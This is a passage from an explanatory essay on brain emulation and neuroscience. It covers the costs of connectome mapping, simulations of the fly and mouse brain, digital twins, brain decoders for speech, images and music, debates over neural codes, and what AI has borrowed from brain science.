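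Imaging and proofreading are harder to shrink. The table assumes a microscope that runs without stopping and records 200 million points per second, spaced 10 nanometres apart. For proofreading, it uses the speed Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* for PATHFINDER, an AI tracing system from Google. That speed is about 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour, 84 times the previous rate, and the table takes this as the volume one proofreader covers in an hour.

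| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw data at 1.4 petabytes per mm³ | 0.7 exabytes | 1.7 zettabytes |
| Imaging with one microscope | 80 years | 190,000 years |
| Proofreading without PATHFINDER | 625 million hours | 1.5 trillion hours |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | 7.4 million hours | 18 billion hours |

Twenty microscopes could therefore image a mouse brain in four years. Zanichelli and colleagues give the price of outsourced proofreading as $10 an hour. At that rate, checking the result would cost about $74 million with PATHFINDER and more than $6 billion without it. The higher figure roughly matches the $7–21 billion that Schons quotes from *Scaling Connectomics*, a 2023 report by the research charity Wellcome that set out a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons, the report estimated that imaging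 would cost another $200–300 million and that the whole project would take up to 17 years.

Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation report, now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost per neuron falling towards $1 by 2030, and gives budgets of $1 billion for a whole mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. At those budgets, mapping could cost about $14 per neuron for a mouse but only about $1.16 for a human.

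The estimate of $100 million for a mouse seems optimistic, because it relies on combining expansion microscopy, PATHFINDER and protein barcodes, which nobody has yet done for a whole mammalian brain. Researchers make the barcodes by using viruses to give each neuron a random combination of marker proteins. If an axon disappears at a damaged slice, they can recognise it by its barcode on the other side. The nonprofit E11 Bio used 18 proteins, enough for 2¹⁸ or about 262,000 combinations. That is too few to give each of a mouse's 70 million neurons its own barcode, but it would usually distinguish a neuron from its neighbours. Getting the viruses into enough neurons is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues mention one injected into the bloodstream that reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells.

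Barcoding is even less practical for people, because the neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive. Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging a human brain within ten years using only electron microscopes would take about 30,000 machines. An advanced microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million to set up. Proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed would add almost $180 billion at $10 an hour, more than the whole $100 billion budget. A human connectome therefore needs another large drop in costs, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't give a year for it.

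### What the fly's wiring predicts

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation of the female fly's brain from the FlyWire map. Shiu also co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, which describes the simulation. It includes more than 127,000 neurons and treats each as a leaky container that fills with input and fires when full. In symbols, the voltage *V* of neuron *i* follows

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = V_{\text{rest}} - V_i + g_i$$

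Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting level at a speed set by τ. The term *g*ᵢ is the input from other neurons. Whenever neuron *j* fires, *g*ᵢ changes by *s*ⱼ × *n*ᵢⱼ × *W* and then fades. Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and *s*ⱼ is +1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. *W* is the strength of a single synapse, which the team assumed was the same throughout the brain. If an excitatory neuron with 30 synapses onto neuron *i* and an inhibitory one with 10 fire together, the input rises by 20*W*. When the voltage reaches a threshold, neuron *i* fires and its voltage resets.

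The map supplied only the number of synapses. The signs came from another group's predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and the electrical constants came from earlier studies. Shiu and colleagues fitted just one number, *W*. They adjusted it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

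The team then compared the simulation with real flies, checking which neurons became active, whether silencing a neuron stopped a behaviour, and whether switching one on produced it. The simulation was right in 91% of 164 cases, which covered feeding and antenna grooming. It also revealed for the first time that a type of taste neuron inhibits feeding. The grooming results are especially encouraging because the team had set *W* using feeding alone. *notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* reports that the team also shuffled the synaptic weights, and concludes that the wiring determines much of the behaviour.

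The fly simulation did far better than the one based on the worm's connectome, which did worse than guessing the average response. This may be partly because most fly neurons fire spikes, while many of the worm's use graded signals, and because researchers can predict whether the fly's connections excite or inhibit. But the tests also differed. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons, whereas Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a signal in two well-studied pathways reached its target. It's much easier to predict that sugar will make a fly extend its feeding tube than how strongly every neuron in its head will react.

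The simulated fly's brain is also unnaturally quiet because its neurons never fire without input. Most of the brain stays silent during a test, and inhibition has no effect on a silent neuron. The simulation leaves out electrical junctions and most chemical modulation. The simulated fly can't become hungry or learn to avoid a bad taste, and Schons points out that it doesn't fly, socialise or sing either.

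### Training a simulation to see

Researchers can also guess a circuit's function and use the guess to fill in what the map leaves out. Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for the part of the fly's brain that processes vision. That part consists of many similar columns, so they used detailed maps of small regions to build a model of 721 columns with about 45,000 neurons. The maps supplied the connections and synapse counts, and data on gene activity indicated which connections excite and which inhibit.

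Nobody had measured how strong a single synapse is for each pair of cell types, or how quickly each type responds. The team treated these as unknowns and trained the model by adjusting them until it could judge the direction and speed of movement at each point in clips from an animated film. Although they didn't train it on recordings from flies, its neurons developed known properties of the real ones. Some responded to brightening and others to dimming, and the cell types T4 and T5 responded most strongly to particular directions of movement. When the team changed the wiring or the signs of the connections, the model did much worse.

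In Marr's terms, Lappalainen and colleagues took the hardware from the map, specified the computation, and used training to find a procedure that connected the two. This is closer to a mechanistic account than Shiu's simulation, because it explains why the circuit has the properties it does. But it depends on knowing what the circuit computes. Biologists had studied motion detection in flies for decades, but nobody could write down a similar training task for the part of the human brain that plans a career.

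Researchers have also had a small-scale success with zebrafish. In one young fish, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 brainstem neurons that hold the eyes steady after they move. A simple model based on this wiring correctly predicted how sensitive different groups of neurons were to eye position in 20 other fish. Researchers can therefore sometimes learn how a circuit works from one animal, despite individual differences in wiring.

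Other teams have given simulated flies a body. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments, and its 2024 version can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles. To make it follow another fly, its developers connected it to the vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial neural network to make a simulated body walk and fly along paths that real flies had taken, including sharp turns. Its success is not evidence that anyone understands how a real fly controls its body. Adding a body does make for a harder test of a brain model, because the model's output changes what the fly senses next, and small errors can build up until the fly falls over.

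### Larger simulations with less data

For mammals, modellers have to guess most of the wiring. The Allen Institute's 2020 model of a column of mouse visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons, roughly 52,000 of them modelled in detail. Its builders estimated the connections from many separate experiments, then adjusted them until the simulated neurons fired at realistic rates. Later experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring. But matching firing rates wasn't enough to find the right model. Another study found that the model failed to reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the cortex until researchers changed the connection strengths and added feedback from other areas.

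The institute has since reported that scientists used a supercomputer to simulate mouse cortex for "virtual experiments" (*one of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*, 2025). These experiments are only as reliable as the simulation's wiring and settings.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, connected by 47.8 trillion synapses. Simulating one minute of activity took up to about two hours on 14,012 graphics chips. The team had no map of human synapses, so they estimated the connections from brain scans of one of the researchers. After tuning, the network's activity matched that person's scans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The match is little evidence that single neurons behaved correctly, because each point in the scans averages over hundreds of thousands of them.

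The Fudan network has as many neurons as a human brain but nothing like human abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of good data a bigger problem than hardware or algorithms. Computers aren't ready for a realistic simulation of a human brain either. Schons estimates that simulating one with even very simple neurons would take about 20,000 graphics chips, which would spend most of their time moving data.

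### Digital twins

A digital twin does not require a map of the brain. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex in *Nature*. They trained it on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons, made while mice watched natural films. They also recorded the mice's pupils and running speed.

The twin is an artificial network with several parts. One uses the film and the direction of the eye to estimate what reached the mouse's retina, and another accounts for the animal's behaviour. A large core processes the output of both, and a final part converts the core's activity into a prediction for each neuron. Wang and colleagues trained a single core on eight mice. For a new mouse, they kept this core fixed and retrained only the parts around it, which gave better predictions than training a whole network on that mouse alone. The mice evidently process films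 similarly enough for one core to work for all of them.

Scoring the predictions takes some care, because a real neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same clip. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between prediction and recording by the highest correlation that any model could reach, given this variation:

$$CC_{\text{norm}} = \frac{CC_{\text{model}}}{CC_{\text{max}}}$$

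If a perfect model could reach only 0.5 and the twin reaches 0.4, the twin's score is 0.8. The twin predicted responses to films it had not been trained on. Its artificial neurons also responded most strongly to lines at the same angles, and in the same parts of the scene, as the real neurons they represented.

The twin does not yet provide a mechanistic account, because the units in its core don't correspond to particular cells. A neuroscientist who wants to know what happens when a drug silences one type of inhibitory neuron can't delete those neurons from the core. A tide table has a similar limitation. With enough past measurements, people can predict high water very accurately without knowing that the Moon causes tides, but the table stops working if someone builds a breakwater, because it contains nothing about how water moves.

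The twin could still speed up the search for a mechanism. A researcher can run millions of images through it overnight, find the ones that should excite a neuron most, and test only those on the mouse. Researchers can also analyze the twin with interpretability methods, although any mechanism they found would only be a hypothesis about the mouse until someone checked it in living tissue.

Immer and colleagues trained a network to predict activity across a young zebrafish's whole brain, using a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons. Adding data from two other fish did not improve the predictions, and predictions further into the future transferred less well to a task left out of the training. Other researchers are mapping the wiring of the first fish's brain, which should show whether a connectome improves the predictions.

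### How far AI shortens the work

AI has shortened tracing the most, but it can save only so much more there. If imaging a mouse brain costs $250 million, PATHFINDER would cut the combined cost of imaging and proofreading from about $6.5 billion to $325 million. Proofreading would then make up less than a quarter of the total, so further large savings have to come from microscopes and tissue preparation.

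Maps and simulations can also help experimenters choose what to test. The fly's 140,000 neurons form nearly 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to stimulate one by one. Pospisil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that only about 0.01% of these pairs share a synapse. If neurons with no synapse between them rarely affect each other directly, about two million pairs remain to be tested. The worm's drifting chemicals are a reason to doubt that assumption, but even a rough shortlist would save a lot of time. A model like Shiu's could shorten it further by predicting which neurons matter for a given behaviour.

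Recording is harder to speed up with software. No method has yet captured more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. In mice, the largest recordings measure about a million neurons twice a second, which makes two million measurements a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, as Schons thinks necessary, would take 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times as many. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to learn to predict what a mammal's neurons do from their structure and molecules.

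AI could help greatly with this because it is a problem of learning from examples, but researchers first have to produce the examples by recording brain activity in many animals and then mapping those same animals' brains. MICrONS provides such data for one cubic millimetre of brain tissue.

### Fly, mouse and human by 2046

Twenty years seems long enough to produce a mechanistic account of the fly brain. Researchers have already mapped its wiring, and they can use genetic tools to switch many types of neuron on and off in living flies. The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the young zebrafish in three to eight years. Zanichelli and colleagues think emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within the decade, for at most a few hundred million dollars. These dates look early, because the best simulation covers little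 more than feeding and grooming, and progress on the worm was slow even after its wiring was mapped. But even if the work takes twice as long as forecast, researchers could have a mechanistic account of most of what a fly does by the early 2040s.

A complete wiring map of the mouse brain by 2046 is likely if someone pays for it, since even Wellcome's slow estimate is 17 years. A mechanistic account of the whole mouse brain is much less likely, because researchers would still have to infer the activity of tens of millions of neurons they can't record. They may well explain some parts, such as the early stages of vision, where they can control the input and already know a good deal about what the cells do.

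A synapse-level map of a human brain by 2046 looks unlikely. It would take tens of thousands of microscopes or a method that nobody has tried at close to this scale. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Allen Institute describes a human emulation as a few decades away, which is consistent with 2046 only on the most hopeful reading.

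The forecast could come true without a map of the human brain. Mice have a cortex too, and if its learning rule is much the same in both species, neuroscientists could discover it in mice and then check it against the limited recordings they can make in people. This is probably the most realistic route. It would work best for abilities that people share with mice, such as seeing and finding their way around, and worst for language, which researchers can study only in humans.

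## Reading speech, images and music from brain activity

Language is hard to study in mice, but researchers have succeeded in decoding it from human brain activity. A man whose speech strangers can't understand now holds conversations using electrodes in his cortex, and researchers can recover the gist of a story from brain scans of someone listening to it. These results look like progress on the neural code, but how much depends on which information the decoder gets from the brain rather than from other sources.

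### How a decoder works

Researchers record brain activity while they know what a person is hearing, watching or trying to say. They train a model to connect the activity with the content, then test it on new recordings. Most systems that produce text also include a language model, which has learned from ordinary writing what words are likely to come next.

The language model is especially useful with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to active parts of the brain. Blood flow changes slowly, so one image can cover up to about 20 words, according to Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) reports that, to deal with this, a team led by Alexander Huth at the University of Texas at Austin scanned three people as each listened to 16 hours of stories, and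 trained a separate decoder for each person. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoders also roughly described silent films the participants watched.

Antonello, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?*, set out the calculation behind this kind of decoder. For a sequence of words *S* and recorded activity *R*,

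$$P(S \mid R) \propto P(S) \times P(R \mid S)$$

The language model gives *P*(*S*), the probability of the words before the brain recording is considered. A second model predicts the activity that each sequence should cause, which gives *P*(*R* | *S*), a measure of how well the words fit the recording. Suppose "I drove home" is four times as likely as "I rowed home" under the language model, but "rowed" fits the recording three times as well. Multiplying the two probabilities favours "drove" by four to three, so the decoder outputs "I drove home" although the brain data favoured "rowed".

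Because no computer can check every possible sentence, the decoder keeps a short list of candidates. It uses the language model to extend each one by a few likely words, keeps the extensions that best fit the recording, and repeats until the scan ends.

### How much comes from the brain

Antonello and colleagues tested what the recordings contribute by having the language model write text without brain data and treating the result as chance. Their best decoder scored 23 standard deviations above chance for similarity of meaning, averaged over three people. The output is much less impressive than that score suggests. In one test story, the speaker runs from someone with a terrible temper and has cigarettes but no shoes or wallet. From one person's scans, the decoder produced a passage about being exhausted after a long day, and from another's, advice about finding jobs. The third person's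 scans yielded a story about having no savings and an abusive, alcoholic father, which gets nearly every detail wrong but is recognisably about something similar.

Both results are real. Text that only slightly resembles the true text can still beat unrelated text by a very large statistical margin when the comparison covers a whole story.

For the participant whose scans worked best, Antonello and colleagues estimated that each two-second scan supplied about 14 bits of information about what the person was hearing, enough to pick one possibility out of roughly 15,000. But people in conversation speak about 160 words a minute, or five words in two seconds, and choosing five words freely from a vocabulary of 125,000 takes about 85 bits. English is far more predictable than freely chosen words, which is why the language model helps so much. Many sentences still fit the brain data, and the decoder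 picks a plausible one.

Better methods should narrow the gap. Antonello and colleagues calculated that a perfect model of how words affect the scans would add at least 2.7 bits. More recordings also help. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording one person for longer helped more than adding people, at least with eight participants. Huth's team originally found that a decoder trained on one person failed on another. Researchers have since transferred such decoders between people by matching the people's brain responses to the same silent films, as *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* describes.

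Electrical and magnetic sensors outside the skull are faster than fMRI but noisier. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) used such recordings from 723 people reading or listening to five million words, and its model could decode some words missing from its training data. *Brain-CLIPLM* takes a more modest approach, which seems sensible given how little information these signals contain. It recovers keywords from the brain signals and uses a language model to build a sentence around them. Control tests check that the result depends on the recording.

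### Speech implants

Electrodes placed in the cortex pick up much better signals. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He could still make sounds, but only people used to his speech could understand him, and only at about seven words a minute. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes, each picking up signals from one or a few neurons, in a strip of cortex that controls the muscles of speech.

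As he tried to talk, a network predicted every 80 milliseconds which phoneme, or basic speech sound, he was attempting. Language models then turned the phonemes into words and the words into a likely sentence, which a computer read aloud in an imitation of his old voice. After half an hour of training on the first day, the system got 99.6% of words right with a vocabulary of 50 words. With a later vocabulary of 125,000 words, accuracy settled at 97.5% for more than eight months, at about 32 words a minute. He used the system for over 248 hours, including at work.

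An earlier implant, described in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, got 23.8% of words wrong with the same large vocabulary. Between the two studies, nobody made a discovery about how the brain forms sentences, and Card and colleagues credit the improvement partly to having twice as many electrodes in the speech area and partly to a better language model.

The system tended to confuse phonemes that people make with similar mouth movements, which suggests that it read instructions for moving the tongue, lips and jaw. The brain has already chosen the words by the time it produces these instructions.

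Text also loses tone of voice. In 2025 Wairagkar and colleagues, working with the same man, turned his brain activity directly into sound with almost no delay, so that he could stress a word or sing a simple melody. Another team in California similarly produced speech, in 80-millisecond steps, for a woman paralysed by a stroke. Listeners understood a little over half of the words in the man's synthesised speech, whereas his text was 97.5% accurate. The tasks differ, but part of the gap is probably because the speech system had no language model to correct the sounds.

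### Inner speech and remembered scenes

Private thought is harder to decode than attempted speech. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested how well the same kind of implant could decode inner speech. Three people silently imagined saying sentences that appeared on a screen. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got 14% to 33% of the imagined words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of the people tried, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

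The team also looked for inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes, the numbers the decoder found tended to rise during the count, as they would if the participants were counting in their heads. But when the researchers asked people to think about something like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The team didn't publish it because they couldn't tell whether it was related to what the participants were thinking.

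Results also vary a lot between people. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* reports that a system identifying which of eight words a person was silently saying was right 79% of the time for one participant and 23% for the other. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Not all thought is verbal. *Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) used brain activity to generate descriptions of videos that people watched or recalled. Six people were scanned while they watched short videos, and a simple linear model was trained to predict from their brain activity how a language model would represent captions of those videos. For a new video, a second language model started from a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly swapped or added words, keeping the versions whose representation best matched the one predicted from the brain. After 100 rounds, the description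 identified the right video out of 100 about half the time. When participants recalled videos, the method still identified the right one nearly 40% of the time for the participants with the best results.

| Task | Attempted or seen | Only imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, 50 words, the man with ALS | 99.6% of words right | 86% |
| Speech, 125,000 words | 97.5% (the same man) | 46–74% (two people) |
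| Picking a video out of 100 | About 50% | Nearly 40% at best |

Horikawa tried to separate the brain's contribution from the language models'. Scrambling the words of a description made it match the brain data less well, so word order carried information beyond the words themselves. Training the decoder on scrambled captions produced scrambled descriptions, which suggests that the second language model wasn't imposing good English by itself. Leaving out the brain's language areas made little difference.

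These are good controls, but the method may still rely partly on what usually happens in videos, because the videos showed ordinary scenes. Nobody has yet checked whether it could distinguish a man biting a dog from a dog biting a man. Horikawa calls the method an "interpretive interface" and says that it doesn't recover the brain's own language.

Pictures raise the same problem and can mislead more easily, because an image generator can produce a sharp, realistic photograph from a vague signal. Jean-Rémi King, who co-wrote the study of 723 people, said in StarTalk's *Mindreading with Jean Rémi-King* that even scoring the results is hard. If someone looks at a horse and the decoder produces a horse slightly to the left, every pixel may be wrong even though the content is right. But a score that counts any horse as correct also gives credit for a mane and a field that the generator made up.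 King said that researchers can reconstruct what people see surprisingly well after scanning each person for 20 to 40 hours. Reconstructions of imagined pictures are better than chance but would not convince anyone who looked at them, partly because imagining something produces a weaker signal than seeing it.

### A song people heard and a song nobody has written

Decoders have also recovered a song from brain activity. *Music can be reconstructed from human auditory cortex activity* (Bellier, Llorens and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from 29 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. The patients listened to Pink Floyd's "Another Brick in the Wall, Part 1", which lasts just over three minutes. Of 2,379 usable electrodes, 347 responded to the song's sound.

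The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the song's spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. They held back 15 seconds at a time for testing, trained on the rest, and converted the predictions into audio. The song was recognisable, and the predictions accounted for about 43% of the variation in the original spectrogram. When the team cut the song into 38 five-second pieces, 36 of the reconstructed pieces matched the correct original better than any other. Data from one patient's 61 responsive electrodes were enough to reconstruct a recognisable version. A listener could make out "all", "was" and "just a brick" in the version reconstructed from another patient's 17.

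The network had trained on other parts of the same recording, with the same guitar, voice and tempo, which made the task easier than reconstructing an unfamiliar song would be. *Neural decoding of music from the EEG* reports a broader test, which used sensors on the scalp to try to identify which of 36 pieces each of 18 people was hearing.

The Pink Floyd result doesn't count against the forecast's claim that nobody will reproduce a creative person's works, because the song didn't originate in the listeners' brains. They heard it, and the network learned to reconstruct the sound from the activity the song caused in their auditory cortex. A microphone in the room would have recorded the song much more accurately. Bellier and colleagues likewise define their subject as the perception of music, not its production.

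A decoder has nothing comparable to work from when a musician has not yet composed the song. No sound is driving the neurons, and the researchers have no original to train the decoder on or check its output against. There may not even be any brain activity that corresponds to the finished song. People often compose by trying something, hearing that it doesn't work, and changing it, so the later bars depend on events that haven't happened yet.

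A composer with a finished tune in mind is an intermediate case. Quiroga-Martinez, Fernández Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding reveals the neural representation of perceived and imagined musical sounds*, studied both heard and imagined notes, and a much better decoder might some day write down a whole imagined melody. But it would only transcribe what a living composer had already composed. Engineers could add a music model to produce polished pieces from very weak signals, but then more of the music would come from the pieces the model was trained on. So decoding doesn't remove the forecast's limit on creative works, and neither does the distinction between a learning rule and learned content, for much the same reason.

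### Whether there is a code to find

All these decoders rely on a relation between brain activity and content, but some people doubt that such relations amount to a neural code that researchers could one day crack. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, published in Scientific American, the science writer John Horgan argues that neuroscientists have too many candidate codes and no good way to choose among them.

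The oldest proposal for how neurons encode information is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes matters. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian found that sensory neurons from frogs and eels fire faster when the stimulus is stronger. A temporal code also uses the timing of the spikes. If a neuron either fires or doesn't in each of six short intervals, a rate code can send only seven different messages, from zero spikes to six. A temporal code can send 2⁶, or 64, because 010101 and 100011 are different messages even though each has three spikes. Other proposals depend on many neurons firing together, or on a few neurons that respond to one particular person. Christof Koch, who helped find neurons that respond to pictures of Bill Clinton, told Horgan that there may be no universal principle, because brains are adaptable enough to keep "inventing new codes as necessary".

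Horgan also describes a thought experiment by the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who imagines a machine that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus. Rose says the recording couldn't reveal what he was feeling, because a bus almost ran him over as a child and his response depends on that history. He says scientists would need his whole life story to interpret the recording.

If neural codes changed as freely as Horgan suggests, a speech implant would soon stop working, yet Card and colleagues found that their decoder stayed accurate for at least twenty days without new training. King points out that written words activate a similar patch of cortex in everyone who can read, even though writing is too recent for a region to have evolved for it. This suggests that brains share some principle for arranging what they learn. Rose is probably right that nobody could read his feelings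 about buses without knowing about the accident. But his argument concerns the learned content of one brain, and a general account of how brains form such associations wouldn't have to include that content.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette made a more basic objection in 2019. He argued that when neuroscientists say a neuron "codes" for something, they are usually describing a correlation that is available to them but not to the brain. Suppose a researcher plays tones of different pitch at the same volume and finds that a neuron fires faster for higher ones. The researcher can then work out the pitch from the firing rate, but only because they know the volume is fixed. Outside the laboratory, volume varies too, and if the neuron also fires faster for louder sounds, its rate no longer reveals the pitch. The rest of the brain has no access to the tone or the experimental conditions, only to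 other neurons' spikes. Brette also objected that codes suggest a message travelling from a sender to a receiver, while in a living animal neural activity causes movement, which changes what the animal senses next.

One reply is that no brain relies on a single neuron. If other neurons respond differently to volume, cells that receive both signals can separate pitch from volume. David Barack and Andrew Jaegle defended the practice more generally, arguing that scientists can legitimately explain a system by dividing it into parts and asking what each part's activity contributes causally.

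Experiments can also test whether the brain uses a signal. In 1990 William Newsome's team gave small electrical pulses to neurons in monkeys that respond to movement in a particular direction. The monkeys became more likely to report that dots on a screen were moving that way. This is hard to explain unless the monkeys' brains use the activity of those neurons to judge movement.

Brette's objection therefore applies to most decoders, though it doesn't show that neural codes are an illusion. A computer that reconstructs a Pink Floyd song from 347 electrodes uses a correlation between the recorded signals and the music, but no part of the brain need use those signals in the same way. The objection is weaker against speech implants because the motor cortex does send commands towards the muscles. However, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, current speech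 implants don't stimulate the brain, so they can't provide the kind of test that Newsome's pulses did.

### Do language models work like the brain's language areas?

Some researchers hope to find the mechanism by comparing the brain with AI systems that already handle language. Scientific American's *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes Ne-* reports a study in which Martin Schrimpf's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave 43 neural networks sentences that people had read or heard. The team tested how well each network's internal activity predicted the people's brain activity. The networks that were best at guessing the next word also matched the brain best, but skill at other language tasks didn't show the same link. Evelina Fedorenko, one of the senior researchers, concluded that brains and language models may share the goal of predicting what comes next.

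That would be a clue to the mechanism, but later work weakened it. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth proposed that learning to predict words gives a network features useful for many purposes, including predicting brain scans. If so, the match doesn't show that the brain is predicting words.

In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found a more mundane problem. Brain activity drifts slowly, so scans taken a few seconds apart look alike. If researchers put some scans from a passage in the training set and others from the same passage in the test set, a model can score well by exploiting this similarity, without representing any language. The team showed that such a model could beat language models on this kind of test. They then applied a stricter split to a dataset that Schrimpf's team had also used, and found that most of the language model's success came from the length of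 each sentence, its position in the passage and the meanings of individual words. Context and sentence structure, which language models handle much better than older software, added only a little.

The match also extends beyond language. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* used a language model's representation of captions to predict how people's brains respond to pictures. The researchers could write a few sentences such as "A plate of spaghetti" and predict which visual areas would respond more to food. The fit probably arises because anything that represents the world in enough detail will group spaghetti with hamburgers and not with skylines. It can't mean that the participants' brains were doing what a language model does, because they were looking at photographs.

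### What a decoder reveals about mechanism

A successful decoder shows that certain information is present in certain recordings. A simple linear decoder, like Horikawa's, also shows that the information is in a fairly accessible form. But decoding doesn't show how the brain produced the information or what the brain does with it. In the text decoders, the part that builds grammatical sentences learned to do so from written text, so it doesn't show how a brain builds them. Digital twins have a similar limitation.

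A brain region can respond to a song without being needed to reconstruct it. Bellier and colleagues found that the left superior temporal gyrus, which processes sound, responded to the song they played. But when they excluded the electrodes over that region from their analysis, the reconstruction got no worse, because other electrodes carried the same information.

Decoding helps most with mechanism when researchers use it to choose between explanations. Kunz and colleagues wanted to know why imagining a word doesn't make the mouth move. They found that an imagined word produces much the same pattern in the motor cortex as an attempted one, only weaker, along with a separate signal that distinguishes trying to speak from imagining it. This counts against the explanation that inner and attempted speech have separate patterns, only one of which reaches the muscles. At least two explanations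 remain. The weaker activity may fall short of a threshold for movement, or the extra signal may act as a gate. To decide between them, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the mouth moves, because recordings alone can't settle it. The single-neuron recordings of conversations that NIH reported in June 2026 have the same limitation.

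## What AI has taken from brain science

If a few facts about neurons have already led to better machines, a partial account of the brain might be enough to build human-level cognition, and it would arrive sooner than a complete one. People who expect this usually cite past cases of AI borrowing from brain science. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, read the original papers behind two of the best-known examples and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that ideas mostly went from AI to brain science.

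The artificial neuron is the oldest idea AI has taken from brain science. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A unit with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. Networks of such units can perform more complex logic. The unit leaves out almost everything else about a nerve cell, including its dendrites and its chemistry. Modern networks still use a closely similar unit. They learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much to adjust the weight of each connection. Engineers derived this method from calculus, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether brains do anything similar.

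### Cats' visual cells and convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple cells", each of which responds to light in one small part of the scene, called its receptive field, and often responds most strongly to a line at a particular angle. They later described "complex cells", which respond to such a line anywhere within a larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network called the neocognitron, with alternating layers modelled on the two types of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues made the design practical in 1989, when they trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, came to dominate image recognition once engineers had faster computers and much larger collections of photographs.

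Engineers did borrow from brain science, but they also assumed that all the detectors of one kind in a convolutional network could be identical copies, shifted to different places in the image. Hubel and Wiesel's recordings contradicted this assumption. Their simple cells varied in shape, and the cells' receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Some cells responded to only one eye and others to both.

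Gershman points out that the unrealistic assumption was very useful. Suppose a layer has 10,000 detectors, each covering a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The network must learn 250,000 weights if every detector has its own, but only 25 if the detectors are copies. A network that reproduced the cat's visual cortex more faithfully would have been harder to train.

Fukushima started from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, but an engineer could have thought of using identical detectors across an image just from knowing that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph. It's hard to say how much later convolutional networks would have appeared without those recordings.

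### Learning from delayed rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards instead of correct answers. A chess program may get its only reward at the end of a game and has to work out which of its forty moves deserved the credit. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, solves this by letting the system learn from changes in its own predictions. After each step it updates its prediction as follows:

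$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

*V*(*s*) is the future reward the system predicts from situation *s*, and *r* is any reward it has just received. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the system learns. The part in square brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose a rat hears a tone, then sees a light, then gets food. It currently values the tone at 0.2 and the light at 0.8. The discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.1. When the light follows the tone, no food has arrived yet, so the reward is 0 and the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52. The tone's value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.252. It rises before the rat eats anything because the light already predicts food.

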